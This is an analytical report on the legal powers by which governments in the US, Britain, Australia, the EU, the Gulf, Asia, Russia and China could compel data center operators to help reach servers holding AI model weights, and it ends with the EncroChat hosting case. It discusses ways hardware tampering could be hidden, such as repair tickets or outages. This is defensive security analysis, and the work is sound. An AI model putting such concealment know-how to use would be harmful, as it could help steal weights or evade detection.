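An order to assist with interception or hacking requires a company to help an agency collect data from a working system. The help can be as simple as opening a door. Whether a building operator can be given such an order depends on which companies the statute covers, and this varies widely between countries.

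A standing duty to install equipment requires a company to build in the means of surveillance before anyone has chosen a target. Legislators wrote most of these duties for telephone and internet companies. In the US, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 covers telecommunications carriers. A data center operator that sells only space and power isn't a carrier, but one that also sells internet access might be.

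No country in this section gives companies as broad a duty to help the security services as China does. The nearest American equivalent is the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets a federal judge order a third party to give reasonable help in carrying out a warrant. The Supreme Court upheld such an order against a telephone company in 1977, and a data center operator could receive one too.

Officers can seize and remove a server from any company that has it on its premises. But seizure is as poor a way to get a protected model as robbery, because the decrypted weights are lost when the server is unplugged and the developer would notice it was missing.

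A government would therefore need one of the other powers to place an interposer in a server that stays in use. At Abilene, an order to Crusoe alone wouldn't be enough, because Oracle controls the host software.

### Section 702 and access to equipment

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The FISA court approves the government's procedures once a year. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence then send written directives to companies. The U.S. Code's *§ 1881a. Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States* requires a company that receives one to "immediately provide the Government with all information, facilities, or assistance necessary", in a way that protects the operation's secrecy.

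Until 2024, the broadest category of company in the law was any other communication service provider with access to communications. That April, Congress added a broader category, which the U.S. Code's *§ 1881. Definitions* describes as "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that is or may be used to carry or store communications. The company doesn't have to be in the communications business. A colocation operator has access to such equipment even if it can't read its tenants' data. Congress exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, but not data centers. It also added "custodian" to the list of people who can receive a directive on a company's behalf.

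The change followed a dispute with a company that refused to help. The company argued that it met neither of two existing definitions of a provider, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and the FISA court agreed. The Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the amendment, cites a New York Times report that the company ran a data center for cloud computing. The government has not confirmed this. The type of provider was still classified in March 2025, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and other groups complained about the secrecy in their *Coalition Letter to DNI Gabbard* (2025).

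Attorney General Merrick Garland told the Senate in a Justice Department letter that the amendment was technical and narrowly tailored. According to a statement in the Congressional Record's *Volume 170, Number 76* (2024), the government intended to use the new definition on an "extremely small" number of technology companies. The department promised Congress a classified list of them and a report every six months. The Brennan Center replies that the situation may be narrow but the wording is deliberately broad. Its argument is stronger, because the promises bind the government only as long as it chooses to keep them. Still, the promises make it unlikely that many building operators have received directives so far.

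Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress extended it to April 30, according to *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026), and then to June 12, when it lapsed. Surveillance continued after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing authorizations and directives stay in force until they run out, that the FISA court can still punish a company for disobeying, and that companies keep their immunity from lawsuits. Because the authorizations are still in force, the government can probably still send new directives under them.

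The current authorization ends on March 17, 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Some members of Congress want to renew the law before the newly elected Congress takes over, and *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to do so through the annual defense bill. Another bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition of a provider. An operator signing a ten-year lease can't know which version of the law will apply for most of the term.

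Even at its broadest, section 702 is badly suited to taking an American developer's weights. The government may not use it to target anyone inside the United States or any US person, a term that includes American companies under FISA. However, it may target a foreigner abroad who uses the developer's chatbot, and that person's conversations pass through the servers that hold the weights. The statute doesn't mention installing a device, but the duty to provide "facilities, or assistance" implies that an operator might have to allow it. The certification that the FISA court approves need not identify the building.

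A company can petition the FISA court to change or cancel a directive. A judge gets the case within 24 hours, can reject a frivolous petition within five days and otherwise has up to 30 days to decide. The court can extend these limits for good cause, and the directive stays in effect in the meantime. Either side can appeal to a review court and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. One company's objection succeeded, but Congress responded by changing the law in 2024.

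### Search orders that reach the landlord

An older part of FISA covers secret physical searches, and the lapse of section 702 didn't affect it. The U.S. Code's *§ 1824. Issuance of order* lets a FISA court judge direct "a specified landlord, custodian, or other specified person" to provide whatever help a search requires. This is the clearest American power over a company that provides only the building, because it applies whether or not the company provides a communications service.

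The order must state what property may be "seized, altered, or reproduced" by the agents. Those words plainly cover copying a drive. They could also cover fitting an interposer, since that would alter a server, but the text doesn't mention surveillance devices, and the government might need a separate surveillance order for what the device collects. The property can also be in transit to or from the target, so the order could be used to intercept a shipment.

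The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target owns, uses or possesses the property, or is about to. A rack that a foreign intelligence service rents through a front company would qualify. A server that runs a chatbot for thousands of customers, one of them a spy, is much more doubtful, and the judge would decide without hearing from the developer.

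A search order against a foreign power or a foreign agent can last a year. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start a search without an order and apply to the court within seven days. Another section of the U.S. Code lets the Attorney General conduct some searches without a court order and direct the landlord to help. The section on court orders gives the landlord no procedure for objecting. The government has to tell the target about a search afterward if it wants to use the results in a legal proceeding, or in some cases if it searched an American's home, so a data center tenant could easily never find out.

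### Does colocation escape the CLOUD Act?

The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute over whether American warrants reach data stored abroad. It added *§ 2713* to the U.S. Code, which requires a provider to disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Investigators normally need a judge's warrant to get the contents. The judge can forbid the provider to tell its customer, and the provider can ask the court to cancel or change the order.

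In *Key players*, a briefing for the data center advisory body Uptime Institute, Rogers (2025) argues that colocation operators typically fall outside this law because they supply space and power while the tenant manages the data. The law applies to providers of communication services and of "remote computing services", and the U.S. Code's *§ 2711. Definitions for chapter* defines the latter as offering computer storage or processing to the public. An operator that rents out floor space provides neither kind of service. Rogers makes an exception for operators that manage customer data, for example as part of a managed service. Swapping a failed disk probably doesn't bring an operator under the law, but a contract to run the tenant's backups might.

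This reading of the statute is convincing. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) points out that the CLOUD Act leaves its central phrase undefined, and one could argue that an operator has custody of the data on every drive in its building. But that question arises only if the operator is a covered provider. The Act also requires providers only to preserve, back up or disclose data, and gives no power to install anything.

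Rogers explains that a cloud provider can be forced to use encryption keys it manages for customers, and that keys stored in the provider's key management service are also exposed. A developer can avoid this by keeping its key server in its own building, because the provider could then hand over only encrypted weight files. Rogers recommends much the same arrangement and suggests that colocation providers could host the key equipment.

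The 2024 change to section 702 removes much of this protection inside the United States. The CLOUD Act depends on control of data, which a colocation operator lacks, but section 702 now depends on access to equipment, which the operator has. If a company moved its key server from a cloud to a colocation site in Virginia, CLOUD Act warrants to the cloud provider would no longer reach the server. However, the colocation operator could receive a section 702 directive that no judge had reviewed individually.

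Rogers's argument is stronger for Europe. Under Section 702, the government collects from communications systems inside the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Rogers writes that American authorities would need a local court to order the seizure of a device in a European data center. The tenant still has to consider what the local government can order for its own purposes.

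### Britain

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows equipment interference, its term for hacking and for physical tampering with devices. A warrant can cover communications, data about the equipment and any other information, which is broad enough to include model weights. The grounds include national security, serious crime, and economic well-being where it is relevant to national security. For the intelligence agencies, a Secretary of State issues the warrant and a Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve it. In urgent cases, the warrant can be issued first and approved within three working days.

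The agency can ask anyone to help carry out the warrant, but only telecommunications operators have a legal duty to do so. The Act defines the term broadly, and a company qualifies if it controls a system in Britain that exists to carry communications. The system includes its cables and other apparatus, so a colocation operator that runs the network inside its building could qualify. A company that is only a landlord probably doesn't, though it could still agree to help.

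Under the official code of practice, agencies can carry out equipment interference remotely or by physically interacting with the equipment. Entering a building normally requires a property warrant under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which the Secretary of State can combine with the equipment interference warrant in one document. British law thus expressly provides for both steps that installing an interposer would require, entering the building and handling the equipment, even if no statute mentions interposers.

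An operator only has to do what is reasonably practicable. It may consult a lawyer, but telling the tenant about the warrant without permission is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

The Act also lets the Secretary of State issue a technical capability notice, which requires a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to assist with future warrants. A Judicial Commissioner must approve the notice. It can impose obligations concerning apparatus that the operator owns or operates, and the removal of encryption applied by the operator or on its behalf.

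Those limits protect a colocation tenant fairly well. The servers and their encryption belong to the tenant, so a notice to the building operator wouldn't naturally cover them. A cloud provider owns or operates its servers, so it could have to keep them ready for interception. An operator that receives a notice can't disclose it without permission. It can ask the Secretary of State for a review, which involves a technical board and a Judicial Commissioner. Since a 2024 amendment, it may not change its systems during the review in ways that would reduce its ability to assist.

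### Australia

Australian law has the plainest wording on hardware. Under the Assistance and Access Act 2018, the government can require a "designated communications provider" to install, maintain, test or use software or equipment, to help with access to devices, and to conceal that anything has happened.

The heads of Australia's domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, and of certain police and anti-corruption bodies can issue a technical assistance notice, which requires a provider to give help it is already able to give. With the communications minister's approval, the Attorney-General can issue a technical capability notice, which can require the provider to build a new capability. Neither notice needs a judge's approval.

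The Australian law's definition of a provider includes companies that install or maintain data processing devices for use in Australia. It probably covers an operator whose remote hands staff repair servers, as well as an outside repair contractor, but it doesn't clearly cover a company that supplies only the building. The law is unusually relevant to interposers because it can apply to people who already have a reason to open the servers.

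Two limits on these notices matter for a developer. A notice can't force a provider to build in a systemic weakness, which roughly means one that affects a whole class of technology. A device in one rack might well be allowed, since it targets a single customer. And an agency that needs a warrant to read what is on a server still needs one even with a notice. The notice then requires the provider to help carry out the warrant.

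The Attorney-General issues computer access warrants to ASIO, while police get theirs from a judge or tribunal member. These warrants expressly allow officers to enter premises, add or alter data on a computer, and take the computer away temporarily. If officers took a server away for an afternoon, the outage would look like a repair to its tenant.

A provider that reveals a notice without authorization faces up to five years in prison, with exceptions such as seeking legal advice. It can ask for a technical expert and a retired judge to assess a proposed capability notice. It can also challenge the legality of either kind of notice in court.

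### France, Germany and the Netherlands

EU members keep control of their own national security, so each has its own intelligence law. For criminal cases, they have had a faster way to get stored data since August 2026, when the EU's e-evidence regulation began allowing authorities in one member state to order it directly from a service provider in another. The regulation covers companies that store data for users. It doesn't require them to decrypt anything, and it gives authorities no right to enter a building.

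French intelligence law allows spying to defend or promote the country's major economic, industrial and scientific interests. A frontier model fits that description well. The Prime Minister authorizes each operation after an opinion from an oversight commission, the CNCTR. If the Prime Minister overrides a negative opinion, France's highest administrative court normally has to rule before the operation can start.

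In France, hosting companies have to supply connection data on request. For stored data, the internal security code lets agents break into a computer system and expressly allows them to enter a private place to install, use or remove the equipment they need. The agents do this themselves, so the law doesn't depend on whether the building operator counts as a telecommunications company. Anyone who helps with an operation and reveals it commits a crime. Hosting companies have no special procedure for objecting and would have to use the ordinary courts. In 2025, during the debate on a drug-trafficking law, the National Assembly rejected a proposal to make encrypted messaging services give investigators access.

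In Germany, the Article 10 Act requires companies that provide telecommunications services commercially, or take part in providing them, to help with surveillance. A 2021 amendment also requires telecommunications companies to help agencies get surveillance software onto a target's device, which can include giving agencies access to company premises and letting them set up equipment there. An interior ministry orders the measure, and the independent G10 Commission approves it.

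A data center that hosts a telecommunications network could come under this duty, but a landlord with no part in the service probably wouldn't. Telling the customer about an order is punishable by up to two years in prison. Objecting to an order is difficult. In 2018 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that DE-CIX, which runs a large internet exchange in Frankfurt, couldn't rely on its users' right to private communications to resist one. In December 2025, German media reported a draft law that would allow the foreign intelligence service, the BND, to enter premises secretly to install surveillance software, and to hack providers that refuse to cooperate.

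The Dutch definition of a communications provider covers hosting companies and others that process or store data for a communications service or its users. The Dutch intelligence services can hack a computer, go through another party's machine to reach it, and enter places to install technical equipment. The responsible minister gives permission, and an independent board, the TIB, checks that the permission is lawful.

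A temporary law in force since July 2024 relaxes this for investigations of states with offensive cyber programs. Once the TIB has approved an operation, the services can add other machines the target uses without asking the TIB again. This helps against hackers who change rented servers every few days, but it also means nobody outside the services reviews each new data center in advance. People who help with an operation must keep it secret, and hosting companies have no special route of appeal.

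### What each power allows

A developer's contract can require an operator to report government orders "where the law allows", but the law forbids reporting orders made under most of the powers in the table.

| Power | Who authorizes it | Does it bind a company that has only the building? | May the company tell its tenant? | How the company can object | Physical installation or entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
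| US, section 702 directive | Attorney General and Director of National Intelligence, with yearly court approval of procedures | Yes, on the 2024 wording | No | Petition to the FISA court, then appeal | Implied |
| US, FISA physical search order | FISA court judge | Yes | No | No procedure in the section | Entry and altering property express; surveillance device unclear |
| US, CLOUD Act | Judge, for contents | No | Yes, unless a court forbids it | Ask the court to cancel or change the order | Not allowed |
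| Britain, equipment interference warrant | Secretary of State and Judicial Commissioner, for intelligence agencies | Probably not, unless it also runs a network | No | Argue that a step isn't reasonably practicable | Physical interference covered; entry express under a property warrant |
| Britain, technical capability notice | Secretary of State and Judicial Commissioner | Probably not, unless it also runs a network | No | Ask for a review | Express for the operator's own apparatus |
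| Australia, assistance and capability notices | Agency head, or Attorney-General with the communications minister | Unclear; probably yes if it also repairs servers | No | Expert assessment of capability notices; courts | Installation express; entry needs a warrant |
| Australia, computer access warrant | Attorney-General for ASIO; judge or tribunal member for police | Officers can enter in any case | No | Courts | Entry express; hardware device unclear |
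| France, computer intrusion | Prime Minister, after the CNCTR's opinion | Agents can enter in any case | No | Ordinary courts only | Both express |
| Germany, Article 10 Act | Interior ministry and G10 Commission | No, unless it takes part in a telecommunications service | No | Courts, with narrow grounds | Both express at telecommunications companies |
| Netherlands, hacking power | Minister and TIB | Duty covers hosting; agents can enter in any case | No | No special route | Both express |

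## What can governments in the Gulf, Asia and Russia order?

Chinese, Indian, Malaysian and Russian laws expressly let the authorities put equipment on a company's premises or into its systems. In all four countries, an operator may have to comply without seeing a judge's order. The Gulf states publish less about their powers, and the United Arab Emirates has never published the main law on its security service in the official gazette.

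| Country | Main power | Who authorizes it | Is a court involved? | Physical installation or entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | State security law of 2003 (unpublished) | The security service itself | No | Security offices inside state-backed companies; devices unclear |
| Saudi Arabia | Counterterrorism law of 2017 | Public Prosecution, Presidency of State Security | No | Searches express; devices unclear |
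| India | Information Technology Act, section 69 | Top civil servant in a home ministry | No | Installation express |
| Malaysia | Security offenses act of 2012 | Public Prosecutor | No | Both express |
| Singapore | Criminal Procedure Code, Cybersecurity Act | Police; a minister in emergencies | No | Access to computers express; devices unclear |
| Indonesia | Intelligence law of 2011, ministry regulation of 2020 | Head of the intelligence agency; ministries and police | Sometimes | Unclear |
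| China | National Intelligence Law | Intelligence agencies | No | Both express |
| Russia | Law on the Federal Security Service (FSB), SORM rules | FSB | Yes, but the operator doesn't see the order | Installation express |

### The Emirates' unpublished law

The Emirati constitution requires the government to publish every law, but the government never published the 2003 law on its State Security Apparatus or the 2011 amendments. MENA Rights Group's *The UAE State Security Apparatus* (2022), a critical study by a human rights organization, relies on a copy of the 2003 law that an advocacy group for detainees obtained. A developer's lawyers can read that copy, but they can't know what the amendments changed.

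According to the copy, the service answers only to the country's president, and no court supervises it. It can gather information on anything that harms the economy or weakens the state's position. It can also ask for any file it considers necessary, and every government authority has to cooperate. MENA Rights Group describes this as a duty on authorities, not private companies. However, the service may set up security offices in companies the government has invested in, and the study mentions no minimum shareholding.

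That provision could cover G42, which is building Stargate UAE. The state fund Mubadala owns part of G42, and the company's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser and the president's brother. If the copy is accurate and the provision is still in force, the service could place its own officers inside the company without sending anyone an order. Those officers wouldn't necessarily be able to open a server themselves, but they could ask a colleague who can.

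The telecommunications law is public and much milder. The UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (3) of 2003 Regulating Telecommunications* (2003) lets the regulator's board, with cabinet approval, issue general instructions to the sector on national security grounds. The law counts installing and repairing equipment connected to a public network as a telecommunications service, so it might cover some data center work. The provision on instructions doesn't mention entering buildings or installing devices.

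Court decisions give little guidance on how the authorities use such laws. According to the law firm CMS, mainland Emirati courts don't follow binding precedent, and there is no comprehensive public record of how the authorities apply the cybercrime law. Data protection law exempts data that security and judicial authorities hold, according to Lex Mundi's *Global Data Privacy Guide* (2022).

### Saudi Arabia

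Saudi Arabia's 2017 counterterrorism law lets the Public Prosecution and the Presidency of State Security, which reports to the king, monitor communications, search property and seize assets without court approval. The law defines terrorism broadly enough to include disturbing public order. In ordinary criminal cases, the head of the Public Prosecution can order surveillance of communications for up to ten days and can renew the order.

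These powers would let officers enter a data center. It is unclear whether they would also justify leaving a device inside a server, and no one is known to have tested the question. A foreign company that wanted to object would have to use the ordinary complaint procedures of a state whose prosecutors issue the orders themselves.

### India and Southeast Asia

India's Information Technology Act of 2000 comes closest to describing what an interposer attack would need. Section 69 covers any information that a computer generates, sends, receives or stores, which includes model weights. The top civil servant in the national home ministry, or in a state's home department, can order interception, monitoring or decryption on grounds ranging from national security to the investigation of any offense. Whoever is in charge of the computer must "extend all facilities and technical assistance", including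 access to the machine, or face up to seven years in prison. Rules issued in 2009 also require the company to help the agency install, maintain and remove the agency's equipment.

No judge takes part, but a committee of senior civil servants reviews the orders every two months. The company has to keep the orders secret. A cloud provider is clearly in charge of its servers, but a company that only rents out racks could argue that its tenant is in charge. That argument is untested.

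Under the Indian rules, an operator only has to decrypt data that it encrypted itself or holds the key for, so it couldn't be made to decrypt a tenant's weights. But the authorities can order whoever holds the key to disclose it, so a developer with an office in India would do better to keep its key server, and the staff who run it, in another country.

Malaysia's Security Offences (Special Measures) Act of 2012 gives the clearest permission to plant a device. The Public Prosecutor can authorize a police officer to enter any premises and install a device to intercept communications that are likely to contain information about a security offense. In urgent cases, a senior police officer can act first and inform the prosecutor afterward. Because the police install the device themselves, the power doesn't depend on whether the operator is a telecommunications company.

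The Malaysian power covers communications, though, which include a customer's conversation with a chatbot but probably not model weights moving between a processor and its memory. Copying a foreign company's product also has little to do with investigating terrorism or organized crime. Still, an interposer installed for a lawful purpose could pick up a key that the investigators had no authority to take.

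Police in Singapore investigating a serious enough offense don't need a warrant to access a computer they suspect was used in connection with it. They can also demand help from anyone in charge of the computer or involved in its operation, which could include a data center technician. They need the Public Prosecutor's authorization to demand decryption keys. Under the Cybersecurity Act of 2018, a minister can also direct any person or organization to take necessary measures against a serious and imminent threat to national security or certain other interests. Parliament extended the act to major cloud and data center companies in 2024.

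Both Singaporean laws deal with investigating crimes and stopping attacks, and neither clearly covers installing a hidden device. It is even less clear what the intelligence services can do, because no published statute sets out their interception powers.

Indonesia is the only one of the four where a judge may have to approve an order. Its 2011 intelligence law lets the head of the State Intelligence Agency order interception for up to six months at a time. If the agency already has enough preliminary evidence against the target, it needs a ruling from the head of a district court. Without that evidence, it can act on its own.

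A separate Indonesian ministry regulation from 2020 requires private companies that run electronic systems, including cloud providers, to give ministries and police access to systems and data. The ministry enforces its rules by blocking services. In July 2022 it briefly blocked PayPal and the game store Steam because they hadn't registered. The threat of blocking works better on a company with Indonesian customers than on a data hall that serves users elsewhere.

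### Russia's standing equipment

Russia requires telecommunications companies to connect their networks to interception equipment before any case arises. The FSB can operate this equipment, which is part of the state interception system SORM, from its own premises. The companies pay for much of it. The law on the FSB also requires them to add equipment and software to their hardware whenever the agency demands it.

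An FSB officer normally needs a judge's approval to intercept someone's communications, but doesn't have to show it to the communications provider. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that this arrangement violated the right to privacy, partly because it let the security services bypass the judge. Russia left the court's jurisdiction in 2022.

Since December 2023, similar duties have applied to hosting providers, which Russian law defines as companies that supply computing power for systems connected to the internet. They must register with the state, meet the security services' technical requirements and keep the services' methods secret. A landlord who rents out racks probably falls outside the definition because it supplies no computing power. The FSB can still second its officers to any company whose management agrees, regardless of who owns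 it.

Standard SORM equipment copies network traffic, so it wouldn't capture encrypted weights or read a server's memory. But staff at a Russian hosting company are used to official equipment that they may not examine or discuss, so an interposer installed as another piece of official equipment would attract little attention. No frontier developer is publicly known to run its models in Russia.

### China's Articles 7 and 14

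China's National Intelligence Law of June 2017 is the best-known such law. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work" as the law provides (translated in Tanner 2017, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*). Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that support. Tanner argues that these articles moved Chinese law from defense to offense. A 2014 counterespionage law already required people to help stop foreign spies, and the 2017 law requires them to help China's own spies.

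Other articles of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) allow officers with approval and credentials to enter restricted places and examine files and objects. Officers can also use or requisition an organization's premises and, if necessary, set up workplaces and equipment there, which they should remove when the task is over. They can ask customs and border officials to waive inspections, which would make it easier to send altered parts abroad.

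None of these provisions mentions a court. Technical surveillance requires "strict" approval, but the law leaves the procedure to other rules. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Tanner points out that the law defines neither "intelligence" nor "obstruct" and gives nobody an explicit right to refuse. People can complain about abuses, but the law provides no way to suspend an order while a complaint is pending.

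The Cybersecurity Law is more specific about technology. Article 30 requires network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the version amended in October 2025. The law applies only to networks in mainland China. A data center operator there that runs its building's network would find it very hard to argue that neither law applied to it.

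### Do Chinese companies abroad have to help?

Whether China's intelligence law applies abroad is disputed, which matters for every data center outside China where a Chinese company is a tenant, contractor or supplier. Huawei commissioned an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that the law's territorial jurisdiction does not cover Huawei's foreign subsidiaries and employees. The firm also argued that no Chinese law lets the authorities demand a backdoor. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, reports that a deputy foreign minister similarly said China asks its companies to obey local law when they are abroad.

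The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling reached the opposite conclusion about subsidiaries. Its *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019) says that a foreign company's subsidiary in China would have to comply with the National Intelligence Law, but the parent company abroad would not. The paper also notes that the law, unlike the Cybersecurity Law, has no geographical limit, and that "organization" could mean a whole corporate group. Chinese citizens working abroad could also come under it.

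The firm based this on a literal reading of an English translation in light of international law, and said expressly that it was not interpreting the law as a Chinese court would. Its most practical argument, which doesn't depend on jurisdiction, is that a parent company in China is certainly subject to the law and can instruct its subsidiary abroad or replace managers who refuse.

A third view is that the law changed little. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national center on China, argues that the law confirms an existing practice. Companies find it hard to refuse because the party-state has power over them that no statute created. Yang gives the example of Yahoo, which long before 2017 supplied information about the emails of the journalist Shi Tao, whom a Chinese court sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005. Yang found no public example of a company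 that had refused such a request and stayed in China.

Carlsson's account fits the evidence best, and it makes the argument over Article 7 less important than it looks. If the state can punish a company's managers at home, legal arguments about the statute won't protect the company's customers abroad. Citizenship is also a poor test for screening staff because, as Carlsson notes, someone with another passport may still have family or property in China that the authorities can threaten.

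But none of this lets a Chinese company open somebody else's server. The power to enter buildings has no legal force in Malaysia, where tampering would be a crime. The Chinese government would gain more by pressuring people who already handle the machines, such as repair contractors, or suppliers inside China, where nobody disputes that the law applies. One such supplier is Montage Technology, the Shanghai company that makes register chips for memory modules. There is no public evidence that it has ever received such an order.

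### Data embassies and the Saudi draft

A data embassy is a data center, or part of one, that stands in one country but falls under another country's law. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to create the first in 2017, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Estonia keeps backups of important state records there. The Luxembourg state owns the surrounding data center, but it promised that its officials wouldn't enter the data embassy without Estonia's consent, much as with an ordinary embassy.

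Saudi Arabia proposed to offer such arrangements on a commercial scale. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on April 14, 2025, as Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes. The draft has three types of hub. A foreign government runs a Private Hub by itself, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). The Extended Hub and the Virtual Hub involve private operators and their customers' data.

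The draft isn't law. The consultation closed in May 2025, and CMS's undated guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reports that the government has not enacted it. The main findings of DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) list several Saudi AI policies and consultations up to July 2026, but not the hub law.

Saudi Arabia may also need the law less than it did. Analysts had told Computer Weekly that embassy status could help the country obtain AI chips that American export rules kept from it. In May 2025, the US dropped those rules, and Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 chips to the state-owned Public Investment Fund before the hub law had advanced.

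Even if the law passed, an embassy would suit a developer less well than it suited Estonia, because embassies protect states. A private company would depend on its own government to negotiate the status and to complain about a breach. The guest country's law would also apply to the machines, so an American hub would be subject to American surveillance powers, including any that cover operators with access to equipment.

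Some governments want cloud providers that no foreign government can compel, which is the reverse of a data embassy. *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026) describes this demand as growing. France's cybersecurity agency, for example, requires companies that supply cloud services to government agencies to be immune from non-EU law. A developer selling to such customers might have to let a local company run the servers, which would put both physical custody and control of the host software within the host state's reach.

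### What is a promise worth if the state owns the operator?

When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed a binding security agreement and gave assurances to the US and Emirati governments. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia later promised the US that they would protect the American chips they buy. The published details of these promises mostly concern keeping the chips away from China. No published text contains a promise that Emirati or Saudi agencies won't touch the servers.

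A promise from the host state not to seize servers would discourage it from doing so openly. If police carried servers out of Stargate UAE, the developer would know within minutes, and Washington could stop the next shipment of chips. Both Gulf states are relying heavily on a steady supply. The Emirati fund MGX has also invested in OpenAI, so stealing and spreading OpenAI's models would damage the state's own investment.

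A hidden device is another matter, because a penalty only deters if someone detects the breach. Suppose a government would gain G from copying a model, would lose L if caught, and has a probability p of being caught. It has reason to keep its promise only if

p × L > G.

At a 5 percent chance of detection, the loss from being caught would have to be more than 20 times the gain to outweigh it. A country that needs hundreds of thousands of chips could face a loss that large. But the government, not the developer, makes this estimate, and the government may be overconfident.

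State ownership of the operator lowers the chance that tampering is detected. The Saudi company Humain, which builds data centers and sells cloud computing, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, and the crown prince chairs both. A state that owns the operator doesn't need to serve a legal order that the company's lawyers could challenge or leak. It can appoint a manager who hires a technician to open a server under a normal repair ticket. This wouldn't break an embassy rule against officials entering the building.

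Ownership alone gives a state much less power over data centers in another country. Singapore's GIC will own part of Theseus Infrastructure, which plans to run data centers for Anthropic, at first mainly in the United States. As a shareholder, GIC may influence who manages the company. But Singapore has no police in the United States, and any technician who tampered with a server there would face American prosecutors.

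Within a government's own borders, its control of the police matters as much as ownership. Under the Emirati law, according to the copy, the head of the security service can hold a suspect for up to 90 days before the case goes to prosecutors. An American cloud engineer living in Abu Dhabi controls host software that the state does not, and threatening to detain him might get his cooperation faster than any order to his employer. A company could reduce that risk by giving administrator access only to staff outside the country.

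A power failure could help hide tampering. Someone who fits an interposer has to shut the server down first, and a grid failure would give the operator an excuse to restart thousands of machines at once. Backup generators would normally prevent that, but the operator maintains those too. Brookings notes that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the machines' physical safety. After a drone strike like those of March 2026, firefighters and repair crews would have to enter the data center whatever the agreement said. Even the 1963 convention on consulates presumes consent to enter in a fire.

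How much a developer has to rely on the promise therefore depends on who runs the cloud. Under the plan for Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster, so the Emirati state could get physical custody of the servers through G42 but would still need a way into the host software. If Humain ran both the building and the cloud in Saudi Arabia, the state could get physical custody and access to the host software through one company it owns.

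## Have states used operators to reach servers?

For more than twenty years, police and intelligence agencies have used hosting companies and carriers to reach other people's data. In the two best-documented cases, European police gained access to encrypted phone services through one French host acting under court orders.

### EncroChat's servers in Roubaix

EncroChat sold modified Android phones for encrypted messaging, mostly to criminals. It ran the service on virtual machines rented from the French cloud company OVH in Roubaix. The most authoritative account of how French police gained access to the servers is the European Court of Human Rights' *A.L. contre la France et E.J. contre la France* (2024), a decision on complaints by two British prisoners.

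On December 21, 2018, a judge in Lille allowed investigators to seize and copy the data on EncroChat's server. A judge authorized a second copy in October 2019. Investigators found more than 70 virtual machines, according to Computer Weekly.

*The Case of Encrochat* (Albrecht, Park and colleagues, 2024), a reconstruction from French warrants and other court papers, found that most of the copied machines had encrypted disks. At first, investigators could not read those disks, just as a technician who took a drive of encrypted model weights could not read the weights. But a few machines had no disk encryption, including EncroChat's servers for Tang, a program that helps other machines on a network unlock their disks without anyone typing a password. A related machine had the password "theskeletonkey", which investigators recovered with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. Albrecht and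 colleagues cracked the same password in a hundredth of a second with a standard dictionary.

Tang unlocked EncroChat's disks, which is roughly what a key server does for model weights. EncroChat kept Tang with the same host as the disks. A developer avoids that mistake by keeping its key server in its own building.

The copies contained payment data, resellers' delivery addresses and details of 66,134 SIM cards. Investigators also decrypted 3,477 notes that users had backed up, but couldn't read anyone's messages. They spent more than a year studying the system before attacking the phones.

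None of these accounts mentions a copy of the servers' live memory. The password cracking suggests that investigators didn't have one, because a running machine keeps its disk key in memory. That is only an inference, since the French government treats the design of its later capture tool as a defense secret.

### From the server to the phones

In January and February 2020, a judge allowed investigators to place a "data capture device" on the server and collect data from every phone connected to it. The Cour de cassation (2022), France's highest court for criminal cases, also describes a device on a server that served the phone network. In French law, the term covers software as well as hardware, and software reached the phones. France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, supplied it, according to Computer Weekly.

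On April 1, 2020, investigators put the spyware on EncroChat's update servers, and the phones downloaded it as an update. The spyware copied everything stored on a phone and then sent the police a plain-text copy of each new message, so nobody had to break the encryption between phones. The French used an Android flaw known as Bad Binder to get past the phones' defenses, according to This Week in Security's *august 23 2026 edition* (2026), which summarizes a Computer Weekly investigation.

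*A Real-World Law-Enforcement Hack* (Albrecht, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that EncroChat sold the phones and ran the service, with its own system for issuing certificates. Anyone who controlled its update servers could therefore reach customers all over the world. By late April the police were collecting data from 31,477 phones in 121 countries. Only 380 of them, about 1.2 percent, were active in France.

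The servers were in France, so French police could reach them, and police from other countries asked the French for help. Britain's National Crime Agency worked with the French gendarmerie for more than 18 months for this reason, according to a British document that VICE obtained. A developer that trusts a host country also has to consider which other governments that country helps.

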